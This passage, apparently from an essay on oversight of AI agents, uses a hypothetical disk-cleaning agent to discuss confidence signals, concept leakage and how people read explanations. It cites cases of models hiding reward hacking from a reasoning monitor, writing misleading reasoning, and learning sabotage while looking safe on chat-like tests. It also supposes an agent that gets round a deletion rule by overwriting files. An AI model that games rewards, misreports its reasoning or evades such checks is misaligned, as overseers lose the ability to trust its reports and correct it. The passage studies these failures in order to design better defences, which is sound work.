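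Designers can reduce leakage by training the concepts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts can still leak, though less. A yes or no also discards the difference between a probability of 80% and one of 99%, which a caution threshold depends on. For the disk-cleaning agent, it would be better to train p only on whether backups existed, so that the reward for deletions does not affect it.

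*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that some leakage is necessary when the named concepts are incomplete, as they usually are. On a bird-recognition task with 22 named concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. Training also penalised the leaky model for errors it made when its concepts were set to their true values, so people could still improve its answers by correcting the named concepts.

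That is a good argument against banning leakage altogether. But a designer can't use the log to diagnose a failure that originates in the 500 unnamed values. A designer who allows such a channel should keep it separate from p and measure how often it changes the agent's decision.

### Signals that training rewards or penalises

A signal can also lose its meaning when training acts on it directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the intended work) to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

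During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the 26% increase means that hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that counted hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

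Written reasoning is not a control parameter, but training could make a confidence reading unreliable in the same way. If training penalised the disk-cleaning agent for deleting folders at low confidence, the network could avoid the penalty by deleting fewer folders or by raising its confidence reading.

Designers can still train the signal if they reward it for being accurate rather than for having a desirable value. Suppose the penalty is (p − outcome)², where p is the reported probability that a backup exists and the outcome is 1 if it does and 0 if not. When the true chance is 80%, reporting 0.80 has an average penalty of 0.16 and reporting 0.95 has one of 0.18, so exaggerating increases the penalty. This works best for facts that the agent can't influence, because an agent rewarded for predicting its own failures could make its predictions come true by failing.

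Asking a model to report what influenced its answer can also distort the report. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes 9,154 trials in which 11 models received prompts containing hints. When the researchers told the models to report such influences, the false positive rate was 68.2%. An engineer could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a log full of reported influences, just as from an empty one.

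### Ways around a named signal

A capable model may stop using a named signal altogether. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes a concept model that predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts. Its leakage score is almost zero, which would normally be a good result. Here the score is low because the model can predict the answer without its concepts carrying any extra information about it.

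The disk-cleaning agent could bypass p without any change to the rule. If the rule covers only the delete command, an agent under pressure to free space could overwrite old files with empty ones. The log would show no deletions at low confidence, although the files' contents would be lost.

A designer can defend against this by applying the rule to effects, such as any irreversible loss of data, whatever command causes it. The designer should also set p to 0.1 by hand and confirm that the losses stop. If they continue, the agent has another way of causing them.

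This defence is less reliable for signals the model itself writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model with that ability could write a normal-looking confidence estimate and act on something else. The designer therefore needs to check the estimate against outcomes and the model's choices.

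### Does a readable agent help its overseer?

Even accurate signals may not help the person reading them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model weighted features such as floor area.

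People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at guessing what it would predict. But the first experiment ended with two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct these errors than people who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In one later experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the transparent model corrected its errors better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In another, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared.

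The participants were members of the public estimating prices, so the size of the effect may be different for engineers looking for faults. Still, an overseer of the disk-cleaning agent would probably do better with a warning such as "another program is writing to this folder" than with four parameters displayed at every step. Before seeing p, the overseer could also judge whether deletion is safe.

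Whether a reading helps also depends on what the overseer already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies of people working with AI. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts, but were little help in judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little that people couldn't see for themselves.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both with the AI and later without it. A reading from a confidence signal that has started to leak could therefore be worse than no reading. The interface should mark a reading as unreliable if the signal failed its latest test.

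People can judge a proposed diagnosis fairly well. When Huang and colleagues asked people to check descriptions of agent failures, the checkers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that the system had assigned and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. Judging a proposed diagnosis is easier than naming a cause unaided, so a fault-injection test should give diagnosticians whichever task they will do in practice.

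### Bad combinations and wrong goals

An agent can fail even when every parameter is within its approved range. Suppose the designer wants the agent to delete a folder only if the true chance that it is backed up is at least 85%. The designer allows an overconfidence of up to 0.05 and a deletion threshold between 0.85 and 0.95. An agent with an overconfidence of 0.04 and a threshold of 0.86 passes both checks, but it deletes folders whose true chance is 82% because it estimates that chance at 86%. Requiring the threshold minus the overconfidence to be at least 0.85 would catch this.

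Sometimes a failure has no single cause. Suppose a failed-backup warning adds 3 units of evidence against the agent's plan, its commitment threshold κ is 4, and checking the backup server would add another 3. The agent's weight on exploration is slightly too low for it to check, so the evidence stays at 3, below κ, and the agent deletes the folder. Either a lower κ or a little more exploration would have saved the files, so diagnosticians who had to name one faulty parameter could reasonably disagree.

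The designer can look for such combinations by changing several parameters together. Four parameters with two settings each, low and high, have 16 combinations, which are easy to test in a simulator. With five settings each there are 625, and the designer may have to test only the six pairs of parameters. Separate parameters help here because a designer can list combinations only of settings that someone has identified.

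Jia tested a different kind of bad combination, in which the models received a valid field from the wrong event. One model followed the field in 96% of cases and another in 53%. A simple check that the field belonged to the current event reduced both rates to about 3%. The disk-cleaning agent would need a similar check to avoid combining an accurate confidence estimate for one folder with a delete command for another.

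Wrong goals are a harder limit, because they don't show up in any control parameter. An agent whose only goal is to free disk space could be well calibrated, check its facts, drop failing plans and demand strong evidence that a deletion will free space. It could still delete the only copy of someone's work, and all four readings would be normal.

Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research show how training can produce such a problem. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the researchers' own paper. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests. All of this could happen without poor calibration or low caution.

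Separation can still help narrow down the cause. If an agent does harm while all four parameters pass their tests, alone and together, the engineer should look for a wrong goal or an execution error. The designer can add 50 runs with a wrong goal to the fault-injection test and let diagnosticians answer "none of the four". The accuracy expected from guessing then falls to 20%, and the new row of results shows how often diagnosticians blame a control parameter for a wrong goal.

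An agent with a wrong goal may have a reason to report false readings, and in that case a clean log is weak evidence. The designer should check the readings against records the agent can't alter, such as a separate list of which folders had backups.
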